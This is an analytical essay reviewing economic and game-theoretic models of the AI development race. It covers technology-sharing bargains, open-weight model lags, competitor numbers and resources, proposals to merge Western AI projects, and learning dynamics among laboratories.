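Paying the laggard instead would avoid narrowing the gap, but the leader might not keep paying. As its lead grew, it would have less to fear from a race, and eventually it could stop paying without provoking one. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before it was too late. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to make a credible threat. Stafford and Trager find cases in which only technology works, typically when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is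 a long way off, and others in which only money works.

The bargain can survive poor monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if that research causes an accident. The laggard still keeps the deal for some parameter values, such as when transformative AI is likely to take many rounds or accidents are very damaging. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises to share one discovery at fixed intervals. That deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader goes so long without a new discovery that it has none left to share.

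Publishing a model's weights is a poor way to persuade rivals to show restraint. Everyone gets them, including states that have promised nothing, and the developer can't take them back if someone breaks a promise. A laggard also won't give up much for technology that it can download for free. Stafford and Trager make the related point that limiting the spread of a technology preserves its value as a reward.

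Their historical case is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a first draft that only restricted them, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees and alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons, so the small number doesn't show how much sharing the technology helped.

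Some evidence suggests that sharing made proliferation worse. Stafford and Trager cite three studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. The help may have made weapons more tempting or easier to build, but countries already interested in weapons may also have been keener to get help. One of the studies found that signing the treaty made a weapons program less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, which is closer to the bargain in the model.

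Such a deal would be harder for AI because its civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart. In Stafford and Trager's model, the shared knowledge is also progress toward transformative AI, so the leader has to trust that the laggard will use it without building on it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model. Most of the largest and best open-weight models in 2026 came from China, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Closed American models were still ahead on many measures. This differs from Bostrom's scenario, in which the leader's own research helps its rivals. When a laggard publishes its weights, it mainly helps other laggards, so the leader may have more rivals without its lead over the closest one shrinking.

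Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag on a given date as the time since a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day for each day without a better open model.

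The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed steadily in Raschka's figures. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI, using its own index, once estimated the average lag at three months, but later estimated it at four months for January to May 2026.

Open models' lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. An open model can even be ahead on a single task. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

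If open models kept improving at the same pace, they would probably overtake a leader that paused for Bostrom's six months of control work. But closed rivals would probably overtake it sooner, since the median lead on Epoch AI's index was only about seven weeks. Open-weight models were therefore not the main obstacle to the leader pausing. They would matter more if the closed laboratories agreed to pause together, because developers outside the agreement could keep going.

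A company might delay releasing a model with dangerous cyber skills to give defenders time to prepare. If open models stay six to seven months behind, the delay may protect the public for only about that long. That gives the company less reason to wait, since it loses sales from the first day.

These lags show how far open models trail closed ones, but not how much sharing has narrowed the race. Measuring that would require knowing how good the laggards would have been if nobody had shared anything. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

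### What competitors did next

There is some evidence that open models reduce the prize. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. The estimate counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, rather than spending, and customers may send routine work to a cheap model but still spend more on an expensive one.

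Leading models continued to earn a great deal. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. @IT reports that Kimi K3 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one index at about half the cost. In the forum post's model, nobody would pay double for an equal product. Real customers may be paying for qualities the index doesn't measure, such as the greater speed and lower error rates that @IT attributes to closed models, or they may be slow to switch.

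The effect of a particular release on rivals is harder to establish. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, although Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31. Epoch AI's records show that OpenAI had announced o3, the larger model in the same family, on December 20, before R1 came out. R1 might have affected o3-mini's release date, but it can't have been the reason OpenAI developed the model.

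In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, after years of keeping its main models closed. This too might have been a response to DeepSeek. Meta moved the other way in April 2026, from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. If pressure from open rivals explains both decisions, we can't use it to predict which way a company will move. Each company's choice may also depend on what it expects the others to do.

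Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, or training their own models on the American ones' outputs. It also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. The timing suggests that Kimi K3 prompted this, but doesn't prove it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI joined a day late. The motives for this step are better documented, because the companies involved stated their reasons.

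Press reports can imply that one event caused another when it may only have come first. In October 2026, Nvidia and the American company Reflection released open models, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax "responded with price cuts". But the article's summary says the companies cut prices "again", alongside updates that made their models cheaper to use, so they may have been following an existing trend.

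Labs release models so often that another launch soon follows almost any release. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5 on February 11, 2026. According to Epoch AI's records, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 six days later, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two days after that. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also each released a model six days before GLM-5. Large models take months to develop, so a lab that launches one within days of a rival's release can at most have changed its launch date in response.

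Stronger evidence would be an internal message moving a launch forward, or a test that a company cut short, after an unexpected release. Researchers could also check whether the time companies spend testing their models changes after such releases. The reactions described here involve prices, licensing, politics and the timing of launches. None of them shows whether developers gave up safety work to stay ahead, which is the subject of Bostrom's argument.

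## More competitors, closer competitors and richer competitors

Shared technology can bring new developers into a race and move existing ones closer to the front. The number of developers, the gap between them and the money and computing power each one has affect the risk in different ways, although people use "more competition" to mean more developers, smaller gaps or greater resources. Any of the three can raise or lower the risk, and a single policy often changes them all.

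### More participants

In the 2013 race model, extra teams never lower the risk when nobody knows any team's ability, or when everybody knows every team's. When each team knows only its own, extra teams sometimes do. The private-information formula gives these risks of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| Teams | *μ* = 2 | *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 3.1% |
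| 5 | 44.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 33.9% |

At *μ* = 2, every extra team makes the race more dangerous. At *μ* = 4, where teams differ more in ability, the race is safest with three or four teams. Five teams are still slightly safer than two, but ten are far more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the dip by noting that only weak teams take risks when information is private, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. That is right, but extra rivals also lead stronger teams to take risks. A team needs a capability of 1.5 to choose full safety against one rival, and a capability of 3 against four. At *μ* = 4, the winner therefore falls short of full safety in 24% of races with five teams, compared with 14% of races with two. Races with five teams are still safer on average, but only because the winners that fall short do so by an average of 17 percentage points,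 compared with 33 in races with two.

The benefit is also small. Five teams are safer than two only if *μ* exceeds about 3.8, and above that value the risk is about 5% or less with either number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and note that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

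Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much stronger effect of numbers. His laboratories pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month, meaning the reduction in hazard when the whole industry slows down, reaches a hurdle:

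$$\text{hurdle}=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}.$$

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate and *κ* is how strongly a head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning. The winner gets a prize *Π*, and every laboratory keeps a business worth *B*. The first term grows with *N* because a laboratory that slows down alone removes only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's main example, this gives:

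| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is an assumption rather than a result. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose *κ* to produce that share. The other rows show how the model's results differ from this starting point.

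Gan's main example also divides a given total hazard among the laboratories, however many there are. If each laboratory instead brings its own fixed hazard, adding a fourth lowers the hurdle slightly, from 8.3% to 8.0%, so each laboratory slows down a little. The total risk still rises because a catastrophe can start at one more laboratory. Looking only at how carefully each laboratory works would therefore give the false impression that the newcomer had made the industry safer.

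Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes nearly the opposite, that recklessness is worst with two competitors and falls when there are more. In his model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any player passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The player with the loosest restrictions therefore determines the risk for everyone. A stricter player loses customers or power without making anybody safer, so in any pure-strategy equilibrium all the players choose the same level. Whether they can stay at a given level depends only on the player who values winning most.

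Suppose they are all at the same level and one of them considers going further. The strength of its temptation is

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\pi\,\alpha}{N(N+\pi)},$$

where *π* is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe and *α* is how much a stronger technology improves the odds. With *π* = 0.5 and *α* = 1, the temptation is 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.043 for ten. In a crowd, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins.

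Gan and Polborn disagree mainly about who is responsible for the danger. In Gan's model, each laboratory adds part of the danger, so its share of the responsibility shrinks as more laboratories join. In Polborn's, a player who goes further than the rest raises the risk for everyone, including itself, by the full amount, however many others there are. Polborn's abstract also overstates his result. By his formula, two is the most reckless number of players only if *π* is below 1. At *π* = 4, three players are more tempted than two (0.38 compared with 0.33). A company that cares about winning more than it fears a catastrophe would have a *π* above 1.

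### Richer participants

Adding a laboratory to Gan's model also adds its computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) isolates the effect of the number of firms by holding the industry's total resources fixed and splitting them among more firms. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

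They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar account of two players. It calls the range in which they race toward an expected loss the "suicide region".

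Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI closer. They also reduce the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical number, but increase it when the number is above.

A much simpler race than the one in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm gets 1 if it builds AGI safely, 0 if a rival does and −1 if anyone causes a disaster. Let *a* be the share of its resources that it devotes to speed. The firm finishes sooner if *a* is higher, but *a* is also the probability that its AGI causes a disaster. Winning immediately is then worth 1 − 2*a*, while letting the race go on is worth *U*. A firm stops moving resources to speed when

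$$\underbrace{(1-2a)-U}_{\text{gain from winning now}}=\underbrace{2a}_{\text{cost of lower safety}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{1-U}{4}.$$

The better the prospects of the race as a whole, the more careful each firm is. With *n* identical firms, those prospects are

$$U=D\left(\frac{1-a}{n}-a\right),$$

where *D* is a discount factor that approaches 1 as the arrival of AGI gets closer. The bracket is what a typical firm can expect when AGI arrives. Extra resources bring that day closer and raise *D*. If the bracket is positive, a higher *D* makes waiting more attractive, so firms put more into safety. If it is negative, waiting means that a probable disaster is nearer, and a firm has more reason to try to win first.

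The next table uses a discount rate of 10% a year. A poor firm would need ten years on average to build AGI if it spent everything on speed, and a rich firm would need one year.

| Firms | Expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk with poor firms | Risk with rich firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | Zero | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | Negative | 26.7% | 28.2% |

Fragmentation also raises the risk, as it does in the paper. The risk is 14.5% when one rich firm's resources stay together, 22.1% when they are split between two firms, and 27.3% when they are split among five.

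The effects of wealth in this example are small, but their direction matters for policy. Governments often propose to limit the computing power available to AI developers. A limit that affected every firm equally would delay AGI. It would also make AGI safer if the industry had many firms, but more dangerous if it had only two. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both capability and safety.

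In the simple race, the critical number of firms is 2 + 1/*L*, where *L* is how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is. At *L* = 1 the critical number is three, but at *L* = 10 it is 2.1, which an industry of three firms exceeds. Two regulators who agreed on everything except the severity of a disaster could therefore disagree about whether limiting computing power would help. Whether it would help also depends on what makes AI safe. If safety depended on the total amount a firm spent on it, rather than the share, extra resources would remain helpful even when the number of firms was somewhat above the critical number.

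### Closer participants

In the 2013 model with public information, races are most dangerous when the rivals are close. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's 2022 draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes races that become safer when the laggard catches up.

In the draft's model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or try to use a version it already has. Its most advanced version is powerful but poorly understood. An older version gives the state a lower chance of winning but is also less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

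A laggard has no older version to fall back on. Suppose that its only version has a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it tries, and that it is sure to lose if it doesn't try. A disaster has a value of −1 to the laggard and losing has a value of −*e*, where *e* is larger the more bitter its enmity towards its rivals. Trying once has an expected value of −0.11 − 0.8*e* and not trying has a value of −*e*, so the laggard tries if *e* is above 0.55 and accepts defeat if *e* is lower.

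Suppose the laggard catches up. The same version is no longer its most advanced, and the laggard has learned to use it more safely, so the chance of disaster falls to 1% and the chance of winning rises to 19%. If both states use this version until one wins or causes a disaster, the race ends in disaster 5% of the time. It ended in disaster 30% of the time when the laggard was behind and gambling while the leader used the safer version.

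With low enmity, the ranking reverses. The laggard stays out while it is behind, so only the leader might cause a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can compete reasonably safely and begins to do so, which raises the risk. With very low enmity, both states wait until the technology is completely safe.

A laggard with strong enmity toward the leader is dangerous only if it also has a realistic chance of winning. In the draft's main result, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race, so a state that is hopelessly behind gives up however much it hates the leader. The draft compares states to runners, where those far behind accept defeat and those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, but those in between can win only by cutting corners.

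This complicates any policy of helping a laggard. A little help might turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one that is still frustrated, while more help might make it cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard quits. Either could reduce the risk, but the draft warns against relying on them and says that reducing enmity may work better. A government would also need to know fairly precisely how far behind the laggard was.

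The models differ in whether a laggard can cause a disaster while it is behind. It can't in the 2013 model with public information or in the second model by Fudenberg and Koh. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, either state can cause a disaster at any time. That model best fits a laggard that could deploy a dangerous system before it reached the front.

Closeness is also less dangerous if nobody can pull ahead. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all advance together. No laboratory can win the prize by working faster, and each fully shares the danger that its research adds. In his model, the laboratories then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, which lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. Publishing late or keeping some research private would bring back part of the race. Gan leaves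 out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own.

### When competition rewards safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies companies that buy access to a language model and build products with it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice loses the agency money and damages its reputation. The agencies can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads them to spend more on this training than would maximize the industry's total profit.

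In Tsoy's model, a company with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. Suppose two agencies sell similar services in a market of 1,000 customers. Each has a cost of 0.40 per unit, and safety training would cut one agency's cost to 0.35. According to Tsoy's profit formula, leaving aside what the agency pays for the language model, its profit would rise by 13.6 and its rival's would fall by 5.0. If the training cost 10, the agency would buy it, even though the two agencies' combined profit before paying for the training would rise by only 8.6.

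Gan's laboratories race because they, too, try to take business from each other. They do so by arriving sooner, while Tsoy's agencies do so by having fewer accidents. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the chatbot less useful, that each agency pays for its own accidents, that the accidents aren't catastrophic and that there is no prize for being first. Under different assumptions, competition can reward the agency that skips the training.

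His result therefore doesn't support the argument that competition will make frontier laboratories safe. In his model, the laboratory supplies the language model, and it may spend too little on safety because the agencies keep part of the benefit. The agencies spend "too much" on safety only in the sense that it lowers their joint profit, and the public might welcome the extra spending.

### Merging the Western projects

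Some plans for governing AI would combine the leading Western projects into one, probably with close government involvement. The merger would reduce the number of participants, give the combined project more resources and change its lead over China. In an essay on the proposal, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure.

The best argument for merging is that Western developers would stop racing each other. Gan's model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both support this. The second model fits a merger better because it pools the firms' resources, whereas going from four laboratories to two in Gan's model means closing two of them and switching off their computers.

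Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to help less than this suggests. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation might restrain companies without a merger. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products to customers who can tell the difference. These pressures resemble the ones in Tsoy's model, and a merger would remove them along with the harmful ones.

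China would still be in the race. If it also had a single project, there would be two participants. When winning matters less than avoiding a catastrophe, participants in Polborn's model are most reckless if there are exactly two of them. Enmity is probably also higher between the United States and China than between two American companies, so the merger would leave the most hostile rivalry in place while ending milder ones.

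Supporters can reply that pooled computing power would give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that China might respond by centralizing too, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large project could also lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. And if its founders had justified it as a way to beat China, they might find it politically hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

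*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a danger missing from the case for a bigger lead. A longer lead may let the leader relax, but it can also convince a capable and hostile laggard that its only chance is to deploy something it doesn't understand. The merger would avoid this danger only if the lead were so long that China gave up, or if the two countries became less hostile.

The merger's effect on security is just as hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target, and spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. Davidson and Hadshar think the merger would be more likely to keep dangerous models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the means to keep trying.

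Their main objection concerns power rather than speed, and in Hirschman's terms it is an argument from jeopardy. One project with no Western competitor would concentrate power, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly built an AI loyal to a small group. They fear this could make a coup easier. Designers could give the project checks and balances, or let many companies sell its services, but whoever controlled the project could later abandon those rules. Separate companies, by contrast, have to keep selling their best systems to survive.

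Davidson and Hadshar's verdict on merging therefore depends on how they weigh the risk of a coup against the risk of losing control over AI. They put the chance of losing control at under 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. Someone who thought loss of control was far more likely could accept all their arguments about power and still favor merging, as long as the merger didn't provoke China into a more reckless race.

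A government could also start its own cautious project and leave the companies separate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help in some environments, and according to UChicago Harris, it could encourage private competitors to be more careful. It would add a participant to the race instead of removing several, and it would work only if the government stayed cautious when a rival was about to finish first.

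## Why a third or tenth participant changes the forecast

Many race models have only two participants, and those with more usually make them identical. In a real race, a forecaster who studies the rivalries one at a time, say OpenAI against Anthropic and the United States against China, and adds up the results can be wrong even if they understand every rivalry perfectly, because a participant's most important rival may change when somebody else acts.

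### Three laboratories and a subsidy

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model laboratories that each decide whether to open their AI models to everyone or keep them closed. A laboratory that opens gains something itself, such as bug fixes from outsiders and easier recruitment. It also gives its rivals something to build on. Write *aᵢ* = 1 if laboratory *i* opens and 0 if it doesn't. Its position in the race is then

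$$\text{position}_i=\text{start}_i+\text{gain}_i\,a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{gift}_{ji}\,a_j,$$

where gift*ⱼᵢ* is what *i* receives if *j* opens. The winner takes everything, so each laboratory tries to maximize its position minus that of its best rival. Positions measure scientific progress, and the model has no safety levels or disasters.

With two laboratories, the forecast is easy. Openness benefits a laboratory if it helps that laboratory more than its rival. This holds whatever the rival does, so each laboratory has a dominant choice, and subsidizing one can't change what the other does.

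A third laboratory can change this. Here is an invented example:

| Laboratory | Start | Own gain from opening | Gifts from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.5 to B, 3 to C |
| B | 8 | 0 | 1 to A, 1 to C |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B |

B never opens, since it would gain nothing and help both rivals. C stays closed too, because opening would gain it 0.2 but give its best rival 0.5. A opens because it moves up by 1, while its best rival, B, moves up by only 0.5. C moves up by 3 when A opens, but it starts so far back that it still trails B.

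Now suppose a government subsidizes openness at C, which raises C's own gain from 0.2 to 3 and leads C to open. If A also stayed open, C would reach 11, just behind A at 11.5. C would then be A's best rival, and A's openness would give C 3 and A only 1, so A does better by closing.

| Who opens | A | B | C | Total progress | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A (before the subsidy) | 11 | 8.5 | 8 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
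| A and C (if A didn't respond) | 11.5 | 9 | 11 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| Only C (after the subsidy) | 10.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 27 | 2 |

The government has spent money to increase openness and speed up progress, but there is still only one open laboratory, and total progress has fallen slightly. The outcome is also worse for anyone who hoped a comfortable lead would give A time for safety work.

Studying either of A's two rivalries alone would not predict the switch. In a race between A and B alone, A opens both before and after the subsidy, because 1 is more than 0.5. In a race between A and C alone, A stays closed both times, because 1 is less than 3. Adding the two doesn't help, because A's net gain from opening is 0.5 against B and −2 against C with or without the subsidy. The three possible pairs together contain every number in the model, but a forecaster who studied only pairs would never compare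 B with C, and that comparison determines which of them A has to worry about.

The size of the subsidy also matters, because A closes only when C's gain exceeds 1.5. If the subsidy raised C's gain only to 1, C would open and A would stay open. Total progress would rise to 29.5, and A would keep its lead of 2.5.

The reversal also depends on A having to open fully or not at all. Mladenovic and colleagues have a second version of their model in which a laboratory can open partly, for instance by releasing its model weights but nothing else. In that version, A would respond to the full subsidy by opening one fifth of the way, the point at which C catches up with B. Total progress would be 27.9, slightly more than before the subsidy. Both versions are reasonable ways to model the same three laboratories, but the subsidy backfires only in the first.

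### Numbers that nobody has

Forecasting a race among *k* laboratories with this model requires *k* starting positions, *k* own gains and *k*(*k* − 1) gifts, or *k*² + *k* numbers in all. That is 6 for two laboratories, 12 for three and 110 for ten. Most would be very hard to measure. A forecaster would need to know, for example, how much faster each of nine rivals would progress if Anthropic published its methods.

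Mladenovic and colleagues keep the count this low by assuming that the effects of different openings add up. But if two laboratories publish similar methods, a rival that has read one paper may learn little from the other. Without the assumption, a forecaster would need every laboratory's position for every combination of openings, which is 10,240 numbers for ten laboratories.

Small errors can change the forecast. Before the subsidy, A opens because its gift to C is only 3. If the gift were 4.5, C would overtake B when A opened, so A would stay closed. A forecaster who misjudged the gift to the last-place laboratory could therefore be wrong about what the leader will do. Mladenovic and colleagues warn that their general condition for an equilibrium is highly sensitive to such errors. They leave for later work the case in which the laboratories themselves don't know the numbers.

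### When the model gives two answers

Even perfect measurements might not produce a single forecast. Suppose a leader starts at 10 and two laggards, X and Y, start at 8. The leader would gain nothing by opening and would raise each rival by 1, so it stays closed. A laggard that opens gains 1 and raises the other laggard by 2.5, but gives the leader nothing.

If neither laggard opens, each is 2 points behind its best rival. X can improve on this by opening, which raises X to 9 and Y to 10.5, leaving X only 1.5 points behind Y, the new leader. Y then has no reason to open, because doing so would bring X level with it. This outcome is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which Y opens and X finishes first.

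A forecaster who knew every number in this race could predict that exactly one laggard would open and that the original leader would lose its place, but couldn't predict from the model which laggard would overtake it. Each laggard would like the other to open, so both might hold out for a while, even though that isn't an equilibrium.

Even a race between two participants can have more than one equilibrium, such as the racing and pacing equilibria in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Which equilibrium they reach may then depend on what happened earlier. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a model in which each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe developer may lose everything. If the probability of that loss is between about 52% and 92%, there is one equilibrium in which every developer is safe and another in which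 every developer is unsafe.

If developers gradually copy whatever earns more, they can all end up safe or all end up unsafe, depending on how many were safe at the start. At a risk of 70%, the model's payoffs imply that safety spreads if more than about 40% of developers start out safe, and dies out otherwise. Two industries with identical incentives could therefore end up at opposite extremes because one started with a few more careful firms.

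### Hard to compute, but not for ten laboratories

Mladenovic and colleagues argue that finding an equilibrium can be difficult even when all the numbers are known. They look for pure equilibria, in which no laboratory chooses at random, and set aside the case in which everyone stays closed. Their main theorem is that deciding whether any other pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every possible race would also provide a fast way to solve a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

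Their proof turns one of these puzzles into a race. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions. The race has one laboratory for each variable, one for each condition, and one extra. A variable's laboratory opens to represent "true". They design the payoffs so that the race has an equilibrium of the right kind only if the puzzle has a solution.

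The proof as written has a gap. The laboratories that represent the puzzle's conditions, and the extra laboratory, lose nothing by opening, so one of them can open in an equilibrium even if the puzzle has no solution. Making them lose a little by opening seems to repair this. More importantly, some laboratories in the proof set their rivals back by opening, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard when openness can only help rivals, which is the case the model is supposed to describe.

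The theorem matters little for forecasting the AI race, because a lack of reliable data would limit a forecaster long before a lack of computing power did. The theorem's hardness result describes how the work grows as the race gets very large. Ten laboratories choosing between open and closed have 1,024 possible combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly, and even thirty have only about a billion. Mladenovic and colleagues also show how to put the search into a form that standard optimization software can solve for small races.

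### Play that never settles

An equilibrium is a useful forecast only if the participants reach one. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied whether players who learn from experience do so. They simulated games between two players, each with 50 possible moves. They drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned.

Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it at each step:

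$$\text{new score}=(1-f)\times\text{old score}+\text{payoff against the rival's current play}.$$

Here *f* is how quickly the player forgets. The player is more likely to choose moves with higher scores, and *b* sets how strongly it favors them. This is a simplified version of a rule that experimental economists have found describes reasonably well how people learn simple games.

In some simulations, both players settled into stable habits. In others they repeated a cycle, or behaved chaotically, never settling or repeating. Chaos was typical when players had long memories and one player's gain wasn't reliably the other's loss. A player might ignore a move for a very long time and then suddenly use it often. If the players' interests largely coincided, play did settle, but it could settle in a huge number of different ways. Galla and Farmer suspect that some games are impossible to learn,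 because no amount of past data would help a player predict its rival.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this to more players. They found that the more players there were, the wider the range of settings in which play failed to settle on a single outcome. For each combination of settings, they started play from 500 random points and ran it for up to 500,000 steps. Payoff tables grow so quickly with the number of players that the simulations could give each player 50 possible moves in two-player games but only four in five-player games.

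For games with a very large number of moves, they could calculate where the boundary lies. When the players' payoffs are unrelated, play settles on a single outcome only if

$$\frac{f}{b}>\sqrt{2.72\,(n-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of players. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 2.3 for three and 4.9 for ten. Ten players must therefore forget three times as fast as two if they are to settle, given the same *b*.

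Adding a third player matters especially in games where the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In these games, two players settle however slowly they forget, as long as they do forget, but three may not settle unless they forget fairly quickly.

If the AI race behaved like this, comparing the equilibria before and after a policy would be the wrong way to find its effect. Researchers would have to simulate how the participants learn, and even then might predict only the range of likely behavior. A calm period would also be poor evidence of stability, because long quiet spells in the chaotic simulations alternated with bursts of rapid change.

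But the AI race differs from these games. Their payoffs are random and lack the structure of a real race, in which some choices are plainly bad. The formula also assumes that players have very many options, while a laboratory's main strategic decisions, such as whether to publish or pause, have only a few. The formula seems to exaggerate the instability when there are few options. In the simulations with five players and four moves each, play settled in some cases where the formula predicted it wouldn't. Laboratories also won't repeat the same race thousands of times.

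Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of learning rules, but some evidence suggests that the choice of rule isn't crucial. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) looked for cycles of best responses, in which each player's best reply leads the others to change their moves until everyone is back at the start. These cycles predicted whether six well-known learning rules would fail to settle, and they were the norm in complicated, competitive games.

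The order in which participants act may matter more. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies players who switch to their best response one at a time. With two players, it makes no difference whether they alternate or move in a random order. With three or more, if they always move in the same order, the share of random games in which they reach a pure equilibrium falls toward zero as the games get larger. If the order is random, they reach one in almost every large game that has one.

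Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three players who each have two possible moves. From the same starting point, players who move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 cycle through four outcomes forever, while players who move in random order eventually reach the equilibrium. AI laboratories release models and change policies at irregular times, which is closer to the random order and is a reason to expect more stability than the learning simulations suggest.

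Looking ahead doesn't guarantee stability either. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) reports an experiment in which groups of people played a game similar to rock-paper-scissors for several players, which rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the group. The groups' choices went around in regular cycles, and reasoning about each other's reasoning drove those cycles, although some economists have argued that it makes people settle down faster. The game was designed to reward being one step ahead, which makes cycles easy to find, and the AI race may not reward the same thing.

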